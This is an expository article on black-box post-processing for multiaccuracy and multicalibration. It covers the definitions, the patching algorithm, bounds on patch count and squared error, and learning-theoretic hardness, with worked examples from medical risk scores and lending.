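# Correcting a Trained Model for Many Groups at Little Cost in Squared Error

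## What do multigroup guarantees ask of a model, and what does a black-box wrapper do?

Multiaccuracy and multicalibration require a model that predicts probabilities to agree with outcomes, on average, within each of a long list of groups. Many models that look accurate fail this test. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) gives the example of a hospital risk score used to decide which patients get a follow-up visit. The score can be right for the patient population as a whole and still run too high for older patients and too low for the patients of one clinic, because errors in opposite directions cancel and a small group barely affects the overall average. The hospital could retrain the model, or it could leave the model unchanged and correct its outputs using some labelled data (cases whose outcomes are already known). Computer scientists call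 the second approach black-box post-processing, and it works as a wrapper around the finished model. Its usefulness depends on whether it can correct predictions for many groups without making the model less accurate overall.

Both conditions came from work on fairness in machine learning. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced multicalibration to protect against cases like that of a lender whose algorithm, tuned for the lender's returns, gives everyone in a poor community the same low score, so that members who would have repaid get no loan. As a warm-up, they also treated the weaker condition, with an algorithm they credit to Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, who found it in 2009 while working on pseudorandomness (the theory of objects that limited tests cannot tell from random ones). In *Multiaccuracy*, Kim, Ghorbani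 and Zou (2018) then built a method around the weaker condition for correcting classifiers that a client can query but not inspect.

### Predictions, outcomes and unseen probabilities

A case $x$ is a set of recorded facts, for example about a patient at triage or a loan applicant. Its outcome $y$ is 1 if the event in question later happens and 0 if it does not. A predictor is a function $p$ that gives each case a number $p(x)$ between 0 and 1. The true probability $p^*(x)$ is the chance that $y=1$ given everything recorded about the case. Nobody observes $p^*$. A lender sees whether an applicant repays or defaults, but never learns whether the chance of repayment was 0.6 or 0.9. The true probability also depends on what is recorded, so adding a blood test to a patient's file can change it.

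The usual measure of overall accuracy here is squared error, the average of $(y-p(x))^2$ over the population. What one would really like to know is the average of $(p(x)-p^*(x))^2$. The two differ by a constant. Write $y-p=(y-p^*)+(p^*-p)$, square both sides and average:

$$E[(y-p)^2]=E[(p-p^*)^2]+E[(y-p^*)^2]+2\,E[(y-p^*)(p^*-p)].$$

Among cases with the same record, $p^*-p$ is a fixed number and $y-p^*$ averages to zero, so the last term vanishes. The middle term does not depend on $p$. For a yes-or-no outcome, it equals the average of $p^*(1-p^*)$, the part of the error that comes from chance.

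A correction that lowers the squared error against outcomes by 0.01 also lowers the squared error against $p^*$ by exactly 0.01, so we can measure progress without seeing $p^*$. But as *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) points out, we cannot tell from labelled data how much error is left to remove. For example, a predictor might give 1/2 to every member of some group and have a squared error of 0.25 there. If every member has $p^*=1/2$, the predictor is perfect and the 0.25 is pure chance. If half the members have $p^*=1$ and the other half $p^*=0$, all of the 0.25 is avoidable. About half the outcomes are ones in both cases, so we can tell them apart only with a recorded feature that separates the two halves. This is why group conditions can improve accuracy.

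### The three conditions

Let $C$ be the group class, the collection of groups on which a guarantee has to hold. A predictor is multiaccurate on $C$, with tolerance $\alpha$, if

$$\Big|\,E_{x\in S}\,[\,p(x)-p^*(x)\,]\,\Big|\le\alpha\quad\text{for every group } S \text{ in } C.$$

In words, the average prediction in each group is within $\alpha$ of the average true probability. Since $y$ and $p^*$ have the same average over any group, anyone with enough labelled members of $S$ can check this by using $y$ in place of $p^*$ in the formula.

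Multiaccuracy does not determine which members of a group get which predictions. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a group in which every member has $p^*=1/2$ and a predictor that gives 1 to half of them and 0 to the rest. The average prediction is exactly right, but people with the same true probability get opposite predictions, and the squared error against outcomes is 0.5, twice what it would be if everyone got 1/2.

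Calibration rules this out by looking at each prediction value separately. For a value $v$, let the level set $S_v$ be the members of $S$ who receive the prediction $v$. The predictor is calibrated on $S$ if

$$\Big|\,v-E_{x\in S_v}\,[\,p^*(x)\,]\,\Big|\le\alpha\quad\text{for every } v,$$

where the definition lets the predictor off for at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the group. With the whole population as $S$, this is the forecaster's ordinary standard: on days with a 60% forecast, it rains 60% of the time. The ordinary standard is easy to meet. Gopalan and Hu note that a predictor which gives every case the overall average rate meets it perfectly, although it is useless for telling one case from another.

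Multicalibration is calibration on every group in $C$ at once. It implies multiaccuracy with tolerance $2\alpha$, because the average error is at most $\alpha$ on all but a fraction $\alpha$ of a group, and the remaining fraction can add at most another $\alpha$. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) expresses these conditions with one formula. For squared error, it requires the average of $h(x,p(x))\cdot(y-p(x))$ to be close to zero for every test function $h$ in some family. The condition is multiaccuracy if $h$ equals 1 on a group and 0 elsewhere, calibration if $h$ picks out a range of predictions, and multicalibration if $h$ picks out the members of a group whose predictions fall in a range.

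Calibration on the whole population plus multiaccuracy on $C$ does not imply multicalibration. Suppose groups A and B are equally large, and in each group the model predicts 0.3 for half the members and 0.7 for the other half. In A the true rates at these two levels are 0.4 and 0.6, and in B they are 0.2 and 0.8. Pooled over both groups, the rates are 0.3 and 0.7, so the predictor is calibrated. Each group's average prediction and average rate are both 0.5, so the predictor is also multiaccurate. Yet within each group it is off by 0.1 at both levels. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, 2026) studies this intermediate combination, which has turned out to be enough for several uses that once seemed to need full multicalibration.

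### One group, half ones and half zeros

An example from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues shows how the guarantee depends on the list of groups. Suppose $S$ has 200 members, with $p^*=1$ for the 100 in a subgroup $S'$ and $p^*=0$ for the other 100. The table compares three sets of predictions at a tolerance near zero.

| Predictions | Squared error in $S$ | Multiaccurate when only $S$ is in $C$ | Multicalibrated when only $S$ is in $C$ | Either condition when $S'$ is in $C$ too |
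|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for $S'$, 1 for the rest | 1 | yes | no | fails |
| 1/2 for everyone | 0.25 | yes | yes | fails |
| 1 for $S'$, 0 for the rest | 0 | yes | yes | holds |

In the top row, every person's prediction is the opposite of their outcome. The predictor still satisfies multiaccuracy on $S$, because the average prediction and the average outcome are both 1/2. It is not calibrated, though, because the event never happens to the people who received a prediction of 1.

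In the middle row, the most important one, all 200 members form a single level set. The event happens to exactly half of them, so the prediction of 1/2 is calibrated on $S$. In lending terms, a hundred people who are certain to repay get the same score as a hundred who are certain to default. Once $S'$ is in the group class, both multiaccuracy and calibration fail by 1/2, because the average prediction on $S'$ is 1/2 and the average true probability is 1. Only one predictor can satisfy the exact conditions on both $S$ and $S'$. Every member of $S'$ must get 1, or the average over $S'$ would be too low, and every other member must then get 0 to keep the average over $S$ at 1/2. In this case, meeting the group condition removes all of the squared error.

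Both conditions therefore protect only the groups in $C$. If $S'$ is not in $C$, the prediction of 1/2 satisfies both conditions, and neither protects the hundred reliable borrowers. If $C$ contained every possible subset, multicalibration would amount to knowing $p^*$ for every individual, which is impossible from a small sample of labelled cases.

### Which groups, how large, and how close

Between those extremes, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues propose protecting every sufficiently large group that a simple computation can identify from the recorded data, such as a group defined by a combination of four attributes or by a small decision tree. These groups overlap heavily, and they need not involve race, sex or any other sensitive attribute. One group might consist of applicants with a short credit history who rent and have changed jobs twice. Because the method does not single people out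 by sensitive traits, it avoids a kind of special treatment that some legal settings forbid.

The class grows quickly under this proposal. With fifty yes-or-no attributes, combinations of exactly four attributes define about 3.7 million groups. Experiments usually use far fewer. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) uses between 10 and 18 groups per dataset. It defines groups of celebrity photographs by features such as hair and skin as well as sex and age, and groups of online comments by the identities each comment mentions.

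The problem is hard because the groups overlap. If they were disjoint, one could recalibrate the model on each group separately. But a 75-year-old patient of the troublesome clinic belongs to two groups, so correcting the predictions for older patients also shifts the clinic's average. Okoroafor adds that separate recalibration fails when there are too many groups to list.

Leaving intersections off the list of groups results in higher calibration error. Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, post-processed models that predict whether emergency patients will need a hospital bed. In the larger of their two cohorts, the average calibration error across groups defined by combinations of ethnicity and gender was 0.083 before any correction. Correcting for ethnicity and gender separately reduced it to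 0.074, and correcting for the combinations reduced it to 0.065.

Applying these definitions requires choosing three numbers. The tolerance $\alpha$ is the largest group error the guarantee allows. The minimum group size $\gamma$ is the smallest share of the population that a group covered by the guarantee may have. It is needed because the observed outcome rate in a tiny group is mostly noise. The discretization $\lambda$ is the width of the intervals used to sort predictions. Real models rarely give many people exactly the same prediction, so in practice a level set is everyone whose prediction falls in the same interval.

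Lett and colleagues set the tolerance at $\alpha=0.01$ and the size cutoff at $\gamma=0.001$, and they applied the cutoff to each combination of a group and a prediction interval. In a cohort of 160,016 visits, the cutoff is 160 visits. At an admission rate of about 30%, the observed rate among 160 visits has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points, more than three times the tolerance, so the procedure can easily correct an error that is not there.

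Discretizing the predictions loosens the guarantee somewhat. With $\lambda=0.1$ there are ten intervals. The working definition in Hébert-Johnson and colleagues skips any interval that holds less than a fraction $\alpha\lambda$ of the group, which is 1% when $\alpha=0.1$. Ten skipped intervals could together hold at most 10% of the group, the fraction $\alpha$ that the definition of calibration already exempts. Replacing each prediction with a single value for its interval changes it by at most $\lambda$, and the final tolerance is $\alpha+\lambda$.

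The meaning of $\alpha$ varies between papers. In the definitions above, it bounds the average error within a group. Kim and colleagues average over the whole population, requiring $E[c(x)(p(x)-y)]\le\alpha$ for every test function $c$ in the class. For a test function that marks a group, the left side is the group's share of the population times the average error inside the group. A group that makes up 1% of the population can then have an average error of 0.5 and contribute only 0.005, which passes a tolerance of 0.01. Guaranteeing an average error of at most $\beta$ in every group of share $\gamma$ or more requires setting $\alpha=\beta\gamma$. The 2026 papers by Lu and colleagues and by Okoroafor also weight errors by group share, and for multicalibration Okoroafor sums the weighted errors over all prediction values. A tolerance of 0.01 therefore protects small groups much less in these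 papers than in the original one.

None of the conditions requires equal error rates across groups, which other fairness standards do. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate the difference with rain forecasts. A forecaster gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B 20%, and it then rains on eight days in A and two in B. The forecasts matched how often it rained in each city. But the forecast on dry days was 80% in A and 20% in B, so a standard that compares forecasts among days with the same outcome would count them as biased, while multicalibration would not. Multicalibration also does nothing about unfairness in the outcomes themselves. If past discrimination has lowered incomes in a community, and with them repayment, then $p^*$ reflects that harm and an accurate predictor will reproduce it.

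### The wrapper

The wrapper starts from a finished model $p_0$ and uses only its predictions on submitted cases. It needs holdout data, which are labelled cases that the original training did not use, sampled from the population the model will serve. It also needs an auditor, a routine that searches for a group on which the current predictions disagree with the holdout outcomes. For a short list of groups, the auditor can check each one. For a rich class, Kim and colleagues train a simple model, such as a ridge regression or a shallow decision tree, to predict the errors of $p_0$. If this model succeeds, the errors are systematic, and its output identifies the people they affect. In their experiments, the auditor was not given the sensitive attributes of interest (race and gender, or skin colour in one set of faces), so it had to rely on features correlated with them.

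The output is a new predictor that calls $p_0$ on each new case and then applies a stored series of patches, leaving $p_0$ unchanged. Each patch shifts the predictions for one group, or for one group within one level set. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that the squared error can rise by at most a small multiple of $\alpha$.

The person who notices the problem often cannot retrain the model. Kim and colleagues have in mind commercial image recognition, where the client buys predictions as a service. They cite the Gender Shades audit of three commercial systems that classify faces by gender. All three were about 90% accurate overall, but they were up to 34 percentage points less accurate on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Clients cannot retrain such a system, and the vendor may have little incentive to do so.

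The other common obstacle is a shortage of data. A minority group may have too few labelled examples to train a complex model but enough to estimate a few averages. The face classifier that Kim and colleagues wanted to correct was trained on a collection of more than 200,000 images, while the smaller of their two audit sets had 855.

Published medical scores are a similar case, because the clinics that use them usually had no part in building them. Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, examined the Pooled Cohort Equations, a formula for cardiovascular risk, and FRAX, a tool for fracture risk, each on more than a million patients. Both were well calibrated overall but not in many subgroups defined by age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. For each subgroup, the researchers calculated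 a measure that compares average predicted risk with average observed risk. Post-processing reduced the variance of this measure across subgroups by 98.8% for the cardiovascular score and 94.3% for FRAX.

A model can also be used on a population that differs from the one it was trained on. Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, simulated such shifts in two experiments, one across time and place and one across migration. Post-processing for multiaccuracy cut the mean subgroup error on the new populations by an average of 71.8% over the two experiments.

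An extreme use came early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Barda, Riesel and colleagues (2020), in *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model*, needed a risk score for members of Clalit Health Services, Israel's largest health organisation, but had no individual records of COVID-19 patients to train on. They trained a model on severe respiratory infection and sepsis, for which data were plentiful. They then took the death rates that Chinese health authorities had published by age group and sex, adjusted them to the Israeli population, and shifted the model's predictions until every group's average was within one percentage point of its target. This took several passes because age and sex groups overlap. They call the procedure multicalibration, but it matches only group averages, so it guarantees only multiaccuracy.

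The team used published rates in place of holdout data, so nobody could test the score before doctors began using it in mid-March 2020. In the meantime, the team relied on clinicians' judgement of the predictions. Outcomes for 4,179 Israeli patients later showed that the uncorrected model had underestimated the risk of death and that the corrected model was much closer.

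## How does the wrapper find group errors and correct them?

The wrapper repeatedly looks for a group whose predictions disagree with the holdout outcomes and shifts those predictions. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues gave two versions of this procedure, and many later methods build on them. The simpler version, which produces multiaccuracy, goes through the groups in $C$ and compares each group's average prediction with its average outcome. If the two differ by more than about $\alpha$, it shifts every member's prediction by the difference, to bring the average prediction to the average outcome. It stops after a full pass through the groups with no shifts.

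### The multicalibration algorithm

To get multicalibration, the algorithm makes the same comparison within each cell, which consists of the members of one group whose current predictions fall in the same interval. The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Give every case a starting prediction.
2. Sort the current predictions into intervals of width $\lambda$.
3. For every group and every interval, skip the cell if it holds less than a fraction $\alpha\lambda$ of the group. Otherwise compare the cell's average prediction with its outcome rate.
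4. If the cell is off, add the difference to every prediction in it. Move any result below 0 or above 1 back to the nearer end.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until a full pass changes nothing.
6. Replace every prediction with the average prediction in its interval.

Step 2 only sorts the predictions and does not change them. Predictions of 0.31 and 0.38 for two patients in the same cell receive the same shift and stay 0.07 apart. The rounding happens once, in step 6.

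The published algorithm starts by predicting 1/2 for everyone. To correct an existing model, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues keep that starting point and add the model's own level sets to the group class. Roth's draft textbook, *Uncertain*, instead starts patching from the given model's predictions, which is closer to what a wrapper does in practice. The same argument shows why the loop stops in both cases.

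Nobody knows a cell's exact outcome rate, so step 3 uses a routine that checks the cell's average prediction against the holdout data. If the true rate is within $\alpha/2$ of that average, the routine reports only that the prediction is close enough. If the true rate is more than $\alpha$ away, the routine returns an estimate of the rate that is accurate to within $\alpha/4$. Between those distances it may do either. With $\alpha=0.1$, the routine accepts a cell with an average prediction of 0.32 and a true rate of 0.36. If the true rate is 0.45, the routine returns a number between 0.425 and 0.475, and the patch raises the cell's predictions by 0.105 to 0.155. Because the routine returns a number only when the average prediction is off by more than $\alpha/2$, the algorithm can reuse the same holdout data over many rounds.

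A stored patch consists of a test for group membership, an interval and a shift. It changes the prediction for a new case only if the case belongs to the group and its current prediction lies in the interval, so the order of the patches matters. For example, if one patch adds 0.13 to clinic patients with predictions between 0.3 and 0.4, a clinic patient at 0.35 moves to 0.48, and a later patch for clinic patients between 0.4 and 0.5 then applies too.

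Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, prove that some final rounding is necessary in general. Suppose half of a cell has a true probability of 0.1 and a prediction of 0.549, and the other half has a true probability of 1 and a prediction of 0.551. The cell's average prediction and average rate are both 0.55, so it passes the check. But as separate forecasts, 0.549 and 0.551 are each wrong by about 0.45. Rounding gives both halves 0.55, their correct combined rate. They also criticise the repeated sorting. Each interval must contain enough cases to give a reliable rate, so the result depends on the choice of $\lambda$, and the damage from a poor choice may grow with every round.

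### What a patch does to squared error

Take a cell that holds a share $m$ of the population, and let $b$ be its bias, the average of $y-p(x)$ among its members. Add a number $s$ to every prediction in the cell. For one case, the squared error goes from $(y-p)^2$ to $(y-p-s)^2$, which is a drop of $2s(y-p)-s^2$. Averaged over the cell, the drop is $2sb-s^2$. Nothing changes outside the cell, so the squared error over the whole population falls by

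$$m\,(2bs-s^2)=m\,\big(b^2-(s-b)^2\big).$$

The best shift is $s=b$, which lowers squared error by $m\,b^2$, the cell's population share times its squared bias. For a cell with 5% of the population and a bias of 0.2, this shift lowers squared error by $0.05\times0.04=0.002$. The squared error against $p^*$ falls by the same amount.

If the bias is only estimated and the shift misses its true value by $e$, squared error drops by $m(b^2-e^2)$, so the patch helps as long as the estimation error is smaller than the bias. In the same cell, a shift of 0.25 in place of 0.2 still lowers squared error by 0.0019, but a shift of 0.45 raises it by 0.0011. The checking routine in the 2017 algorithm triggers a patch only when the bias is at least $\alpha/2$, and its estimate is off by at most $\alpha/4$, so every patch lowers squared error by at least $\tfrac{3}{16}\alpha^2 m$. This guarantee doesn't hold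 for a wrapper that estimates rates from too few cases.

Clipping predictions to the range from 0 to 1 cannot increase the squared error either. Every $p^*(x)$ lies in that range, so moving an outside value to the nearer end brings it closer to $p^*(x)$. For example, if a shift moves a prediction to 1.05 when the true probability is 0.9, clipping it to 1 reduces the gap from 0.15 to 0.10. Clipping can leave a little bias in the cell because some members did not receive their full shift, and the next pass may have to patch the cell again.

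The size of these gains depends on whether the group class separates cases where the model errs in opposite directions. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, give an example from a predictor of whether a language model's answers are correct, which they had already multicalibrated on question topic. Among computer-security answers with a predicted 70–80% chance of being correct, the average prediction was 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers were correct, so the predictor looked well calibrated on them. The researchers then split these answers by whether the language model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers. Where it had, the average prediction was 75.6%, but 50.0% of the answers were correct. Among the rest, the average prediction was 76.4%, and 90.6% were correct.

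These figures imply that about 39% of the answers in the cell were of the overconfident kind. By the formula above, correcting both parts would lower the squared error inside the cell by about $0.39\times0.256^2+0.61\times0.142^2\approx0.038$. On four question-answering benchmarks, adding groups based on the model's reasoning lowered squared error on held-out data by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with using topic groups alone.

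### Correcting one group can disturb another

In this example, the population has three equal parts: older patients treated outside a clinic, older patients treated at the clinic, and younger patients treated at the clinic. Their true probabilities are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7. The two groups in $C$ are older patients and clinic patients, which overlap in the older clinic patients. The model starts by predicting 0.5 for everyone. The table shows the simpler, multiaccuracy version of the loop. A group's error is its average prediction minus its average true probability.

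| Step | Older, elsewhere | Older, clinic | Younger, clinic | Error, older patients | Error, clinic | Squared error against $p^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +0.20 | 0 | 0.0400 |
| Shift older patients by −0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.0133 |
| Shift clinic by +0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | +0.05 | 0 | 0.0067 |
| Shift older patients by −0.05 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0 | −0.025 | 0.0050 |

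The clinic's average prediction was exactly right at the start, but correcting the predictions for older patients made it wrong. Correcting the clinic's predictions then made the average for older patients wrong again. Each new error is half the size of the previous one because the two groups share half their members.

However, the squared error falls at every step, so the loop can never return to an earlier set of predictions. Each patch on a group whose error exceeds the tolerance removes at least a fixed amount of squared error, and there is only a limited amount to remove, so the process must end. The process in the table stops after three shifts with a tolerance of 0.03, but with a tolerance of zero it would go on forever, with smaller and smaller shifts.

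For shifts on whole groups there is a shortcut. Roth observes that addition gives the same result in any order, so after any number of patches each prediction equals the original one plus a single total shift for every group the case belongs to. One can therefore solve for the totals directly, by choosing one number per group to minimise squared error. The solution leaves no group error at all, and its squared error is no higher than that of any sequence of group shifts. In the example, the totals are −0.267 for older patients and +0.133 for the clinic, and the squared error against $p^*$ is 0.0044. (Clipping breaks the equivalence, because its effect depends on the order.)

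In this example, the multicalibration algorithm does better than the exact multiaccurate solution, which leaves the predictions for each part of the population wrong by 0.067. After the first shift, the clinic's patients lie in two intervals. The predictions of 0.3 are correct, but the patients predicted at 0.5 have a true rate of 0.7. The algorithm raises only the second set of predictions, by 0.2, and every prediction then equals the true probability. A patch on one cell can still disturb another, because the people it moves into a new interval join the group members already there and can change that cell's average. This can't go on forever, again because the squared error keeps falling.

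### How many patches?

The same reasoning gives a limit on the number of patches. A group in $C$ has a population share of at least $\gamma$, and the algorithm ignores cells that hold less than $\alpha\lambda$ of their group, so every cell it patches has a share of at least $\alpha\lambda\gamma$. In their proof, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues credit each patch with a drop of at least $\alpha^2/16$ times the cell's share. The squared error against $p^*$ is at most 1 at the start and cannot go below 0, so the number of patches is at most

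$$\frac{16}{\alpha^3\lambda\gamma}.$$

With $\alpha=\lambda=\gamma=0.1$, this is 1.6 million. For multiaccuracy, the calculated limit at the same settings is about 5,300 patches, because whole groups are much larger than cells and each patch removes more error.

The limit for multicalibration is higher than necessary. Each patch lowers squared error by exactly $b^2-e^2$ times the cell's share, which is at least three times the amount in the published proof, and using the exact drop reduces the limit to about 530,000. The proof also allows for a starting predictor that is as wrong as possible on every case. An algorithm that starts at 1/2 cannot be more than 0.25 away from $p^*$ in squared error, which cuts the limit by another factor of four. A trained model usually starts closer still. *Multicalibration Yields Better Matchings* (2025), which applies the method to predictions used for choosing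 matchings, proves that the limit shrinks in proportion to the starting squared error. If a model starts 0.02 away from $p^*$ in squared error, the 2017 algorithm would need at most about 11,000 patches.

Most importantly, the limit assumes that every patch hits the smallest allowed cell with the smallest bias that triggers a correction. At these settings, such a patch lowers squared error by less than 0.000002, while the patch on 5% of the population in the example above lowers it by 0.002. Implementations can look for the large gains first. The greedy version described by Roth and by Fedorova and colleagues patches the cell with the largest product of share and squared bias in each round. Fedorova and colleagues give a toy example with three equally common cases, whose true probabilities are 1, 0 and 0 and whose predictions are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.2. If each of the first two cases is a group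 in the class, the greedy rule sets the second prediction to 0 and then the first to 1. These two patches lower the squared error from 0.497 to 0.013, and the remaining error is within the tolerance.

The number of patches matters because the wrapper has to store them all and apply them in order to every new case. Each round of checking also takes time. Four-attribute combinations can define 3.7 million groups, so with ten intervals, one pass over them checks up to 37 million cells, even if none needs a patch.

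### Searching without a list

The running time of the 2017 algorithm grows in proportion to the number of groups, so a very large class needs an auditor that can find a bad group without checking every one. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use a tool from learning theory, the weak agnostic learner. It takes a sample of cases, each with a label $z$ between −1 and 1. Write each group in $C$ as a function $c$ that equals 1 for members and −1 for everyone else, and fix two thresholds $\rho\ge\tau>0$. The learner has to satisfy one condition:

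$$\text{if some } c \text{ in } C \text{ has } E[c(x)\,z]>\rho,\ \text{it returns } h \text{ with } E[h(x)\,z]>\tau.$$

The function $h$ can take any values between −1 and 1 and need not correspond to a group in $C$. The learner is agnostic because the definition assumes nothing about where the labels come from. It is weak because $h$ may fit the labels much less well than the best group does. Kanade (2026), in *Agnostic Learning, Multicalibration, and Omniprediction*, suggests $\tau=\rho^2$ as an example. With that choice, if the labels correlate at 0.1 with some group, the learner only has to return a function that correlates with them at 0.01.

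The wrapper audits a predictor for multiaccuracy by running the learner with the residuals $y-p(x)$ as labels. If the predictions are too low for some group and too high for everyone else, that group correlates with the residuals, and the learner returns a function $h$ that also correlates with them. A second run with the signs reversed catches errors in the other direction. The patch then adds $\tau h(x)$ to every prediction, so different people get different shifts. Kanade shows that each patch lowers squared error by at least $\tau^2$. The correlation between $h$ and the residuals reduces the error by at least $2\tau^2$, and the size of the shift adds back at most $\tau^2$ because $|h(x)|\le 1$. There can therefore be at most $1/\tau^2$ patches, or 10,000 when $\tau=0.01$, no matter how many groups $C$ contains. Once the learner returns a function whose correlation with the residuals is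 below $\tau$, the learner's definition implies that no group in $C$ correlates with the residuals by more than $\rho$, and the loop can stop.

For multicalibration, the auditor runs the learner separately on each interval, with the label set to zero for cases outside it. The learner then has to detect very small correlations, which are hard to tell apart from noise. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues require $\rho$ to be at most $\alpha^2\lambda\gamma/2$, which is 0.00005 when all three parameters are 0.1. With these values, the smallest cell that counts holds 0.1% of the population, so a bias of 0.1 in that cell contributes only 0.0001 to an average over everyone. The labels in their proof are half the residuals, which reduces this to 0.00005.

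Auditors used in practice are usually simpler. Kim and colleagues used ridge regressions and shallow decision trees as the learner in their experiments, without a proof that these meet the definition. *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression*, by Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, shows that ordinary squared-error regression can do the search.

Okoroafor assumes a stronger tool, a routine that returns the group in $C$ that best fits a set of weighted cases. With it, an algorithm can learn a multicalibrated predictor in a number of calls that depends on the complexity of the class and the error allowed, but not directly on the number of groups. Checking a predictor that someone else trained can be harder. Okoroafor's definition of error sums the absolute values of a group's errors over all prediction values, so finding the worst group requires working out at which values its outcomes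 run above the prediction and at which they run below. Okoroafor's procedure tries every combination, which takes $2^m$ calls for a predictor with $m$ values, or 1,024 for ten values and more than a million for twenty. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory holds, no efficient method can approximate this error for every class, even when the best-fitting group can be found quickly.

An easier test allows a different worst group at each prediction value and needs only $2m$ calls, or 20 for ten values. The error it measures is never smaller than the ordinary error, so a predictor with a small error on this test is multicalibrated. A regulator could use it to confirm that a vendor's score is multicalibrated, but a large error would not prove that the score isn't.

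### Multicalibration is about as hard as learning

A weak agnostic learner is enough to achieve multicalibration, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed how to turn any multicalibration algorithm into a weak agnostic learner. This learner takes labels between −1 and 1, runs the algorithm with those labels as the outcomes and the whole population included among the groups, and outputs the sign of each prediction.

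Suppose the labels average about zero overall but correlate with membership in some group $S$. The average label in $S$ must then be clearly above zero. Because the predictions are calibrated on $S$, their average there must match, so they cannot all be near zero. They are also calibrated on the whole population, so labels are positive on average where predictions are positive and negative on average where predictions are negative. The signs of the predictions therefore correlate with the labels. A constant guess handles the two remaining cases, a group smaller than $\gamma$ and labels that are mostly of one sign. The resulting learner meets the definition for any $\tau$ up to the smaller of $\rho-2\gamma$ and $\rho/4-4\alpha$. With $\rho=0.4$, $\gamma=0.05$ and $\alpha=0.01$, that is 0.06.

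Multicalibration on a class is therefore about as hard as weak agnostic learning on it, up to factors polynomial in the parameters. Agnostic learning is hard for rich classes, so multicalibration is too. Kanade gives the example of linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of a case's features with zero. Finding the linear classifier that makes the fewest mistakes is NP-hard, and researchers conjecture that the problem remains hard even if the learner may output another kind of function. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues conclude that, under cryptographic assumptions, the worst-case running time of any multicalibration algorithm must grow at least as fast as some power of the number of groups.

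These results matter when the class of groups is too large to list. A hospital that wants to protect twenty named groups can have its auditor check all two hundred cells on every pass, but for a class too large to list, the auditor must rely on a learner that works well on some kinds of pattern and poorly on others. If an audit finds nothing, the predictions may be right for every group, or the learner may be too weak to find the errors. A wrapper with a ridge regression as its auditor protects the groups whose errors a ridge regression can detect.

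Multiaccuracy might seem to avoid this difficulty because it asks for less, and a multiaccurate predictor alone can indeed be a poor learner. Kanade gives an example with three yes-or-no features, all eight combinations equally likely, where the outcome is the majority of the three. The group class contains every group that the first two features can define. A predictor that flips the third feature and then computes the majority is perfectly multiaccurate, because the flip doesn't change the average prediction in any of these groups. But it is wrong whenever the first two features differ, which is half the time. A simple rule from the class, which predicts 1 when the first two features are both 1, is wrong only a quarter of the time. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (2025) proves that in some cases like this no processing of the predictor's output gives even a weak learner.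 If the predictor is also calibrated on the whole population, it gives a strong agnostic learner, one that does nearly as well as the best rule in the class.

The negative result applies to a single multiaccurate predictor. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* that repeated calls to a multiaccuracy algorithm give a strong agnostic learner. Each call returns a predictor that is multiaccurate within the level sets of an average of the earlier predictors, and the final predictor combines the results of all rounds. In the three-feature example, the second call recovers the truth. Among the cases where the first predictor gave 1, those whose first two features differ all have outcome 0. These cases form a group in the class, so the new predictor must give them 0.

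The method needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^5$ calls to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best rule in the class. The opposite conversion, from agnostic learning to multiaccuracy, needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$. Both are polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, so a class that is too hard for agnostic learning is also too hard for multiaccuracy.

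## How much squared error can the correction add?

Each patch lowers squared error, but a model can satisfy the condition that the patches work towards and still be inaccurate. Suppose, as in the earlier example of 200 people, that $p^*$ is 0 for half the population and 1 for the other half, and that the group class contains only the population as a whole. The constant prediction 1/2 is then perfectly calibrated, but its squared error against $p^*$ is 0.25. If the original model $h$ gave every person the correct 0 or 1, replacing it with the constant 1/2 would satisfy the condition but raise the squared error from 0 to 0.25.

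A careless run of the 2017 algorithm, which starts by predicting 1/2 for everyone, would find no cell to patch, stop immediately and return that constant.

Adding more groups may not help. Globus-Harris and colleagues point out that a constant predictor stays approximately multicalibrated even with very many groups, if the groups are randomly chosen subsets of the population. In the example, about half the members of any large random group have $p^*=1$. That share has a standard error of 0.005 in a random group of 10,000 people, so a thousand such groups would probably all pass at a tolerance of 0.02.

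The same paper shows that exact multicalibration alone guarantees a predictor as accurate as $p^*$ if and only if, on every part of the population where $p^*$ varies, some function in the class has lower squared error than the best constant. Checking this condition would require knowing where $p^*$ varies, so in practice the accuracy has to come from how the wrapper builds the new predictor. The wrapper can start patching from $h$, or it can start from a constant and add the level sets of $h$ to the groups.

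### Starting from the original model

Since neither exact patches nor clipping can raise squared error, a loop that starts from $h$ produces a predictor at least as accurate as $h$, however many exact patches it makes. In the example, $h$ has no bias anywhere, so the loop leaves it unchanged. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, describe post-processing as a way to make an arbitrary predictor multicalibrated while only lowering its squared error. Their definition tests the raw prediction, without intervals, so no rounding is needed.

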